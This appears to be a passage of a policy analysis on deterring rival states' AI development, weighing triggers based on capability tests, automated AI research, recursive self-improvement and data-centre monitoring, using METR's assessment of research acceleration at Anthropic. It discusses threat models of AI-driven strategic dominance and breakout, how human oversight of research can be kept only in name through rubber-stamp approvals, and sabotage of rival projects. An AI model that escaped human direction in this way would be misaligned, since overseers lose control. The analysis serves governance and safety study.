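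A fixed model therefore seems most likely to change the balance of power through subnuclear weapons made of software. A strategic monopoly would probably need either a model far beyond today's or a long lead, and sustained improvement is the more obvious way to get either.

### Terrorists and rival states

Who holds the model matters as much as what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for rival superpowers, because it influences the intentions of leaders who have a great deal to lose. They propose nonproliferation for terrorists, who are less predictable, meaning that states keep dangerous models and the chips to run them out of terrorists' hands.

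For nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the level of an expert virologist. Thresholds suit this purpose because the danger from terrorists begins when they get access to the model, and the developer usually decides when that happens. A test that comes too late to warn of internal use can therefore still come in time to stop a release. If open models trail closed ones by four to six months, a dangerous result for the best closed model also gives governments about that long to prepare for a comparable model that anyone can download.

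This warning can fail if somebody steals the model before its release or gets around the safeguards on the public version. Nobody can recall open weights if further training or better tools later take the model over the threshold, so the threshold needs a wide margin.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much more sceptical of capability thresholds as a basis for restraint between states. They reject a plan in which the major powers would voluntarily pause once tests found hazardous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Safeguards on public models are also less reassuring here, because a government might persuade or compel a company on its territory to switch them off, as AISI did for its tests.

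If the fixed model is itself the weapon, a threshold measures the right quantity, because the model's level of ability threatens the rival. But the time *T* between first use and irreversible harm could then be very short, perhaps weeks, and a rival that waited for the published result would almost certainly respond too late.

A state could gain time by lowering its cyber threshold, but only if scores on the test it uses rise gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A trigger based on that test alone would have gone from giving no warning to being fully met in a single generation of models.

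## Measuring the improvement process instead of the model

Test results for finished models can go from no cause for concern to serious concern within one generation. Research on the next generation happens every day, and a company can measure it by counting things such as the code its staff add, the tasks they hand over to AI and the chips its AI agents use. If continued improvement shifts power, these measures should be more informative than a test score. But most of them track activity rather than the progress that worries rivals.

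### Code written by AI

Anthropic disclosed on 2 November 2026, in documents for its planned share offering, that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company had put the share at 80% in May, Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Anthropic counts this itself and could do so daily, so the figure can be very up to date. But it can rise by less than ten more points, whatever happens to research.

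Code volume has no upper limit as a measure. In the three months to the end of September, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research did not speed up 45-fold, because coding is only part of it and AI may write longer or less useful code than people do.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what such figures imply. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, applied several standard economic models, and found in every one that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion and says that colleagues disagree. A simple model of this kind makes research output proportional to

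*C*<sup>*a*</sup> × *N*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>,

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is everything else researchers do, and *a* is the weight of coding. If *a* is one third, eight times as much code doubles research output. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6. The result therefore depends on the quality of the code, which a count of lines leaves out.

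### Tasks that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the rest of the job. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but had not reached AL5 in any area.

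The index does not measure speed. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the tasks that people still led took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with the tasks people lead, or smaller if the tasks it took over had not been delaying research.

The kind of task also matters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from science, such as choosing hypotheses and deciding which ideas get computing power. At the time, AI seemed most valuable in engineering. An index of this kind could rise a long way on engineering alone while people still decided the direction of research.

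Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Six months of data is weak support for that projection, especially if Claude took on the easiest tasks first. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work has its own risks.

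### What staff say

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

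The answers also depend heavily on the question. In METR's (2026) own survey, respondents put the median gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, but the gain in speed at 3 times. A person who works three times as fast may spend the extra hours on things that were not worth doing before. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having the AI and having every technical employee get four hours' work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's models are very unlikely to be that useful.

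### Chips for AI researchers

A company has to assign chips to AI agents before the agents can do any research, so the computing power assigned to them is probably the earliest of these signs. One example is the 100-fold increase, mentioned earlier, in the share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to coding agents. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform in August.

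Anthropic therefore already has the "fleet of thousands of AIs" in Hendrycks's example of a red line, but it does not have full automation. A state that adopted his wording could not tell from the number of agents whether a company had crossed the line. It would have to find out what work people still do.

Anthropic can roughly sort its computing by purpose. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. But computing is an input, so the figure would be the same whether thousands of agents spent a month on experiments that led nowhere or made a breakthrough.

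### A threshold on speed

Anthropic's older policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) growing as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 1,000-fold. The current policy still requires the pace to double, but measures it by progress in capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which is an ordinary capability threshold. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of improvement.

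The doubling counts only if automated research, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so it does not have to wait for it to happen. The test also covers substantial acceleration before AI can do all of the research, a case that METR (2026) said the argument in the company's February risk report had overlooked.

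To apply the test, a company needs a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute as how many times more computing power an older model's developers, using their own algorithms, would have needed to match a newer model, given about three months to adapt. Doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency quadruples effective compute. Progress compounds, so doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor, which is how Anthropic got from 35-fold to about 1,000-fold. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

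None of these units identifies the cause of a speed-up. For that, an observer has to estimate AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that is due to AI doing the research and not to more money, chips or staff. Let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the earlier pace, *v* the pace now, and *v*<sub>c</sub> the pace the same company would have now, with the same chips and staff, if its researchers had no help from AI. Then

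*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub> = (*v*/*v*<sub>c</sub>) × (*v*<sub>c</sub>/*v*<sub>0</sub>).

The first factor on the right is AI's contribution and the second is everyone else's. Test scores can be used to estimate *v* and *v*<sub>0</sub>, but not *v*<sub>c</sub>, which describes a hypothetical company. Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models, but Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research, not to AI assistance.

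### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to estimate all of these quantities. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it.

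Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. About 15 key staff also gave interviews. Anthropic declined a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors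 how to go faster.

METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

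The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

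METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it as of October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the unredacted reasoning, which is that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the argument for the 80% estimate, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

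With METR's central figures, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one. By the formula, AI would then be making research roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is large but short of a doubling. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at METR's lower figure of 1.3 and about 2.1 at its upper figure of 3.

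METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if causes other than AI mattered more than it thought, if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, or if the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify. It may have underestimated the acceleration if further automation speeds up progress again. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. METR would have considered a marked acceleration surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up computing, yet most of the staff on the project now think one has probably happened. Their judgment deserves some weight, although it is based largely on evidence nobody else can see.

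### Whether chips explain the speed-up

The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics including OpenAI's David Holtz and Google DeepMind's Seb Krier questioned the study's rigour or pointed to Anthropic's spending on computing, which seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Growth in spending can explain acceleration only if that growth speeds up. If a company triples its training compute every year, each year's increase contributes equally to progress, and the pace stays the same. METR looked for faster growth in training compute and ruled it out.

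A better objection in the newsletter is that training is not the only use of chips. Anthropic's agents write code, design experiments and generate training data on chips that run finished models, and every leading company has expanded that kind of computing enormously since METR's baseline period. The resulting progress is hard to credit to either AI or money, because Anthropic needed both.

AI's share of the speedup depends on what the imaginary company without AI help does with its chips. If it leaves the agents' chips idle, *v*<sub>c</sub> is low and most of the speedup is attributed to AI. If it uses them for more experiments, *v*<sub>c</sub> is higher. Suppose those experiments would have raised the pace to 1.4 times the old one (an invented figure). AI's share of the extra 0.9 would then fall from 80% to about 56%. Assuming the company uses the chips for experiments seems the fairer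 test, since "the same chips" ought to include the ones that now run agents. Outsiders cannot run this test from METR's public report.

Hyperdimensional also distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its own successor. It treats METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but of almost no strong recursion, because people probably still usually specify the well-specified tasks. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. By the definitions in *Superintelligence Strategy*, METR measured a fast improvement process, not a recursion.

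Salvaggio doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters for self-improvement. They contain the same kind of automatically checkable problems that models train on, so scores can rise quickly without research judgement improving as much. He cites a summer 2026 study in which agents working on questions from unpublished research papers handled the engineering but failed to drop approaches that were obviously not working. The objection limits METR's result but doesn't refute it, because METR claimed a doubling only for well-specified tasks.

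### A doubling of what?

Anthropic and METR published a series of estimates and judgements in the second half of 2026 that look contradictory at first.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
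| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 on the index; about 2 overall |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | Threshold met |

Part of the explanation is that the last two entries cover different things. The system card assesses one model, while in the filing, according to Zinner, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner's article lists a bot as its second author, but it quotes and links to the filings.

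The baselines differ too. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy, as Zinner describes it, uses both the pace the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. If the expected pace accounts for today's chips and staff, it is the same as *v*<sub>c</sub>, and by METR's central figures, Anthropic is at about 1.6 times that pace, not 2.

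The fastest earlier progress might also have been quicker than METR's average. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If that faster period lasted long enough to count as the baseline and ran at, say, 1.3 times the older trend, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on the same policy and assessment and concludes that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She emphasises the comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain the doubling, which METR's 80% would satisfy. Informed people can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed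 the threshold.

METR does not think the matter was clear earlier in the year either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Because the uncertainty around the best estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, a threshold of exactly 2 will often produce such disputes.

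In Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold leads to closer supervision. The company plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats from people and AI systems, but it does not commit to slowing down. Anthropic can therefore tolerate wrongly judging whether the threshold has been crossed, whereas a rival that used the same threshold as a reason for sabotage could not.

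### How late the measures are

Anthropic's filings contain the best evidence that measures of the improvement process can lag. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened.

Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a change in trend shows only after several models. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year and the rate doubles to 24. The new trend then gains a point a month on the old one. If models typically land three points above or below the trend, a model released three months after the change could fit either trend, and an observer would need half a year or more, and probably several models, to tell the two apart.

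METR's case took longer. The index shows the rate changing around October 2025, and METR published its finding 13 months later. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the rate had otherwise not changed. If METR's calculation of 1.97 for July is about right, Anthropic made its November determination almost four months after it had nearly reached the threshold.

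The number of chips assigned to agents, the tasks handed to them and the amount of code merged can all change months before the next model exists, but they are poor guides to the pace of progress. Anthropic's code per engineer rose 45-fold while its progress roughly doubled. A state that set a trigger on one of these measures would get an early warning but would not know how much progress had sped up.

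Anthropic's "observe or expect" clause is a way around this, because a forecast about pace can be made early. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

Toner and colleagues recommend systematically collecting measures of broad AI ability, benchmarks for skills specific to AI research, and signs of how far automation has progressed inside companies. They found that access to this information depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that the early transparency laws do not focus on it. They also warn that better data may not settle whether automation will be rapid or plateau. Workshop participants on each side made different assumptions about how AI research works,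 so the same new figure could fit both views. They conclude that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

Sarma and colleagues add that companies do not systematically report how much of the research AI does. Among the reporting gaps they identify, the extent to which model improvements trace back to AI-generated ideas comes closest to the missing counterfactual. A company could track this by recording who or what proposed each change to its training methods as the changes are made. METR's data included something similar for people, attributing progress to particular staff. But the company must test the ideas in a model before such a record can show whether AI mattered.

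More permanent access could reduce reporting delays. On 15 October Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees office space and access broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. Evaluators on site could notice a change in chip allocation or internal forecasts within days, but they would still have to wait for new models to find out whether progress had sped up.

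## Whether a trigger on automated research would come earlier

If power shifts because AI systems improve AI, a state could set its trigger on automated research instead of hacking and virology scores. It could respond when a rival starts a recursion, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or when a rival has a model that could do AI research by itself, whether or not the rival has put it to work. A well-timed test for that ability would come before any sign of a recursion, because a developer needs the ability before it can start one. The second trigger could therefore come earlier than the first, even though it is another capability threshold and such thresholds are criticised for coming too late.

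### MIRI's conditions for a red line

In April 2025 MIRI listed seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat, such as whether the deterring state can carry it out. The other three concern the red line. A rival must not be able to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate clearly where it is. MIRI's example is an invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the implicit line is the start of a large-scale attack, which nobody could launch unnoticed.

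A recursion meets the first condition fairly well if it is the main path to AI dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, but a state that got a decisive weapon from a fixed model would not need a recursion. Monitoring is the bigger problem. MIRI calls a response to AI systems already capable of recursion "as late in the game as one could possibly react". MAIM treats AI that writes software by itself as acceptable, and MIRI fears that a rival could quickly turn such AI into a decisive weapon, such as a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. The deterring state would have only that short time to notice and act.

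*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the same problem in terms of breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Deterrence is stable only if rivals can detect a breakout and respond to it in less time than that. In the earlier notation, *D* + *R* has to be less than *T*, with *T* now counted from the moment the state leaves the permitted level.

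### How long a recursion would take

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion begins, which would leave time to detect it and respond. At the other extreme, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports a programme on recursion at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), said in the programme's announcement that recursion "will compress years of AI development into days", though a slogan in an announcement is weak evidence. Chan and colleagues estimate, with wide margins, that going from full automation to a tenfold pace would take about 17 months, which supports the slower view. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something".

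Even on the slower view, a trigger on recursion is not safe, because the developer's lead starts growing well before superintelligence arrives. If a recursion ran at ten times the rival's speed, and the rival needed 90 days to notice and respond, the developer would gain 810 days of extra progress, or more than two years.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the point. They write that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, the transparency measures built for MAIM could still help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. They don't say what those lines would be.

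### Crossing the line a little at a time

Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for an aggressor advancing in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI expects this problem with recursion because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They compare the situation with nuclear deterrence and argue that gradual progress towards superintelligence includes no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch.

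For example, the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads had reached 26% by August after rising about four points a month. If it kept rising at that rate, a rival government would have trouble explaining why it attacked at 58% when it had tolerated 54%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". States could start with an ambiguous line, clarify it through continuing talks, and use early, limited sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

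The cyber comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government that takes down a power grid knows it has done so. A company that automates its research one task at a time might cross the line without anyone deciding to, and might notice only afterwards, as Anthropic's warning to investors suggests. Vague threats work best on leaders who know they are approaching the line, so a company would have to track its own automation closely and tell its government.

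Still, vagueness could make the response earlier. A state that escalates by degrees can begin with a protest or a minor disruption while the evidence is uncertain, instead of waiting for the rival to cross one precise line. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods such as recursion, so that a rival determined to build superintelligence would at least prefer safer ones. That incentive could work even if the trigger would come too late.

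The RAND strategist Michael Mazarr thinks there is no single line to find. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state impose its will. He quotes an earlier essay criticising MAIM, in which he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller predicted that each side would study the other's work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely with or without MAIM.

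If Mazarr is right that change will be gradual, a late trigger matters much less, because *T* is long and a rival can adjust along the way. But he is describing how superintelligence spreads through the economy and the armed forces, and research inside one company could move much faster. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper argues that this potential speed makes attempting a recursion a bid for dominance, which other kinds of AI development might not be.

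### Where routine AI-assisted research ends

States that wanted to use recursion as a trigger would first have to agree on what it is. Current definitions differ on whether it is an ability or a process, which affects when the trigger would be met. The Harvard Gazette quotes Anthropic's summary, an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A model could meet that definition on the day its training ended. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation with no human intervention. A company could therefore have a recursive system by Anthropic's definition for months before it met the institute's.

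The timing of a trigger on automated research depends on whether it covers weak or strong recursion, a distinction Dean Ball draws in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball points out that metalworkers used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and AI has been an input to better AI for years. These are all weak recursion, so a trigger on it would have applied to every serious AI developer since before the argument about MAIM began. Strong recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its own successor, has never happened as far as anyone knows. A trigger on strong recursion would be much more selective, but it would come at the end of a long period of weak recursion that could itself give one side a large lead.

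Ball distinguishes the two by asking who sets the tasks. This is a sensible question, but an outsider would find it hard to answer because the chips, agents and code could look the same in either case.

A company could also satisfy the letter of the rule by having a person sign off on the AI's work. Suppose AI systems draw up 200 research proposals a day and one manager approves them all, spending two minutes on each. People still formally direct the research, but the manager only has time to skim. Ball wants the law to keep humans in control "not just in name but in actual fact". Inspectors would probably have to look for evidence of that, such as how often people reject or change what the AI proposes.

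Nobody has settled this question. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Institute for Security and Technology, December 2026) examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursion and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursion need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Two governments that distrust each other would find it even harder to agree.

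### Testing the ability before using it

A test of research ability avoids part of the definition problem, because the tester measures what a model can do and does not need to know who is directing it. A trigger based on such a test can also come earlier.

A developer's new model becomes able to do useful AI research on day 0. The developer starts using it internally on day 30 and from then on progresses at three times the speed of its rival. It finishes its usual evaluations on day 75 and releases the model on day 120. The rival government learns of each event on the day it happens and needs 60 days to respond, after which the developer gains nothing further. With *s* for the developer's speed relative to the rival's, the extra progress it makes before the response takes effect is

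(*s* − 1) × (*D* + *R*),

where *D* is again the time from first internal use to the alarm. An alarm on the day of release gives a *D* of 90 days, so the developer gains 2 × 150 = 300 days of progress. If the alarm comes before internal use, *D* is negative. The table adds a test of research ability on day 20 and varies the speed and the response time.

| Alarm raised at | Day | Speed 3, response 60 days | Speed 10, response 60 days | Speed 3, response 10 days | Speed 3, response 180 days |
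|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 120 | 300 | 1,350 | 200 | 540 |
| Usual evaluations | 75 | 210 | 945 | 110 | 450 |
| First internal use | 30 | 120 | 540 | 20 | 360 |
| Research-ability test | 20 | 100 | 450 | 0 | 340 |

(The last four columns give the developer's extra progress in days.)

At speed 3 with a 60-day response, the test on day 20 saves 200 days of progress compared with waiting for release, but only 20 compared with an alarm at first use. Most of the gain comes from raising the alarm early, and a hacking test on day 20 would raise it just as early. The advantage of testing research ability is that the result bears directly on whether the developer could start a recursion.

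If the speed is only 2, roughly the rate at which METR found Anthropic's models improving in October relative to the company's earlier pace, the developer gains 150 days with an alarm at release and 50 with the early test. A rival might be able to tolerate a 50-day gain. At speed 10, even the early test leaves the rival more than a year behind. The response time matters as much as the date of the alarm. A government that needs six months to act loses 340 days even with the earliest alarm in the table, more than a government that acts in 60 days loses by waiting for release.

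If people stay in charge of the research until day 90 and the developer then hands it over entirely to AI, a trigger on recursion itself comes later than the developer's usual evaluations, the kind of threshold it would replace. An alarm on day 90 leads to 240 days of extra progress, even if the speed stays at 3 after the handover and the rival notices at once. On these figures, the trigger would come before the evaluations only if the developer handed over the research before day 75 or evaluated the model much later.

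The example assumes that the response works completely, which makes every trigger look better than it should. MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a project, because developers can go back to the last good version of a model and spread their work over several sites. It also reports that in war games the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. If the response only reduced the developer's speed from 3 to 2, the developer's lead would keep growing by a day every day. An early alarm would still help by leaving time for a second attempt.

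### How early a test would have to be

In the example, the rival loses nothing only if its response takes effect by day 30. If the response takes 60 days, the alarm would have to come by day −30, a month before the model can do the research. No test of that model can trigger an alarm that early. A rule requiring developers to wait after a test, like the one discussed earlier, would solve the problem if the wait lasted as long as the response. The alternative is to set a lower threshold that an earlier model would cross.

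Whether a lower threshold works depends on how smoothly research ability rises. Hacking success on Zero Energy went from nothing to complete in a single generation of models, but research ability has so far risen more gradually. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that need four to eight hours. If success on the longer tasks rose at a constant rate, agents would have passed 25% around the end of June and would reach 50% in about March 2027. A government could ask questions at 25%, demand inspection at 50%, and treat some higher rate as grounds for sabotage.

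An average like this doesn't show the obstacles that matter most for recursion. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A fully autonomous project would have to do every necessary task, including those where agents succeed least often, and choose what to work on. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. The overall rate could pass 50% while AI remained far from running a project by itself. Alternatively, people could remain necessary for one or two tasks until a single new model could do those too.

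The most direct evidence suggests that a trigger on automated research may not warn outsiders earlier. OpenAI did not announce that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement until the day of release, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company had already been using the model internally. Outsiders were therefore warned on the equivalent of day 120, even though the threshold covered the right ability. A developer could warn them earlier by publishing a precautionary finding before it was sure, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber ability.

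The test could also raise false alarms. Because research skills arrive with general progress in programming, as MIRI points out, each new leading coding model would come closer to the threshold, whether or not its developer meant to automate research. A sound test would show which models could do the research, but not whether a developer planned to use them for it or sell them to software companies.

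### A trigger on chips and data centres

A state could set a much earlier trigger by watching the equipment instead of the models. MIRI proposes red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in the data centres that frontier AI requires. If the rival in the example raised the alarm when construction of a large data centre began, 300 days before the new model could do research, a 60-day response would take effect on day −240 and the developer would gain no extra progress. Even a response that took nearly ten months would finish in time.

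MIRI's proposal would forestall advanced AI altogether, delaying some of its benefits, whereas MAIM tries to leave room for ordinary AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about attacks on data centres that merely run consumer services, and a trigger based on size alone would make such attacks more likely. The case for a computing trigger therefore depends partly on whether frontier AI development should continue.

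AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, illustrates the risk of a false alarm with a scenario. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is in fact preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 data centres are big enough to set off the computing trigger and that five of them will host a project that really threatens the balance of power. The probability *q* that any one alarm is justified is then 10%. Under the earlier condition for acting on uncertain evidence, that is far below the 50% needed for sabotage in the example, but above the 5% that justified a minor precaution. An inspection might be about as minor, in which case the trigger would justify asking to look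 inside, but not an attack.

The trigger can also miss a real danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that, by Arnold's account, took considerably less money and infrastructure to develop than American frontier models. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, and senior American policymakers said they were surprised. Arnold concludes that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides by themselves. He wants intelligence agencies to also track new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, all of which are harder to observe from outside than a data centre.

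A developer might also not need much new computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that other states could fairly easily sabotage a large pretraining run, but would get little warning if a developer needed only a small amount of further training on an existing model. The danger would grow once models could automate AI research, because breakout times might then be very short even with limited chips. States might have to delete such models and return to weaker ones, and rivals would struggle to verify that no copy survived. A trigger on computing power is therefore most useful before anyone has a model that can automate AI research.

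States have accepted limits on visible equipment before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which countries destroyed existing ships, and the nuclear START treaties, and suggests that dismantling data centres or chip factories could lengthen breakout times in the same way. Warships had few commercial uses, though, while a data centre can switch between running a bank's software and AI research within a day.

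### What an outside state could see

The hypothetical timeline assumed that the rival learned of each event on the day it happened. In reality, some of the earliest events are easier to detect than others.

| Trigger | What a rival could observe without help | What it would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Buildings, heat, power supply, some chip purchases | What the chips are doing |
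| Research-ability test | Nothing, unless the developer publishes | The model, or the results |
| Internal use | Hints, such as unexplained research results | Records of who or what uses the chips |
| Recursion | Perhaps faster releases, months later | Evidence of who directs the research |
| Public release | The model and its system card | Little |

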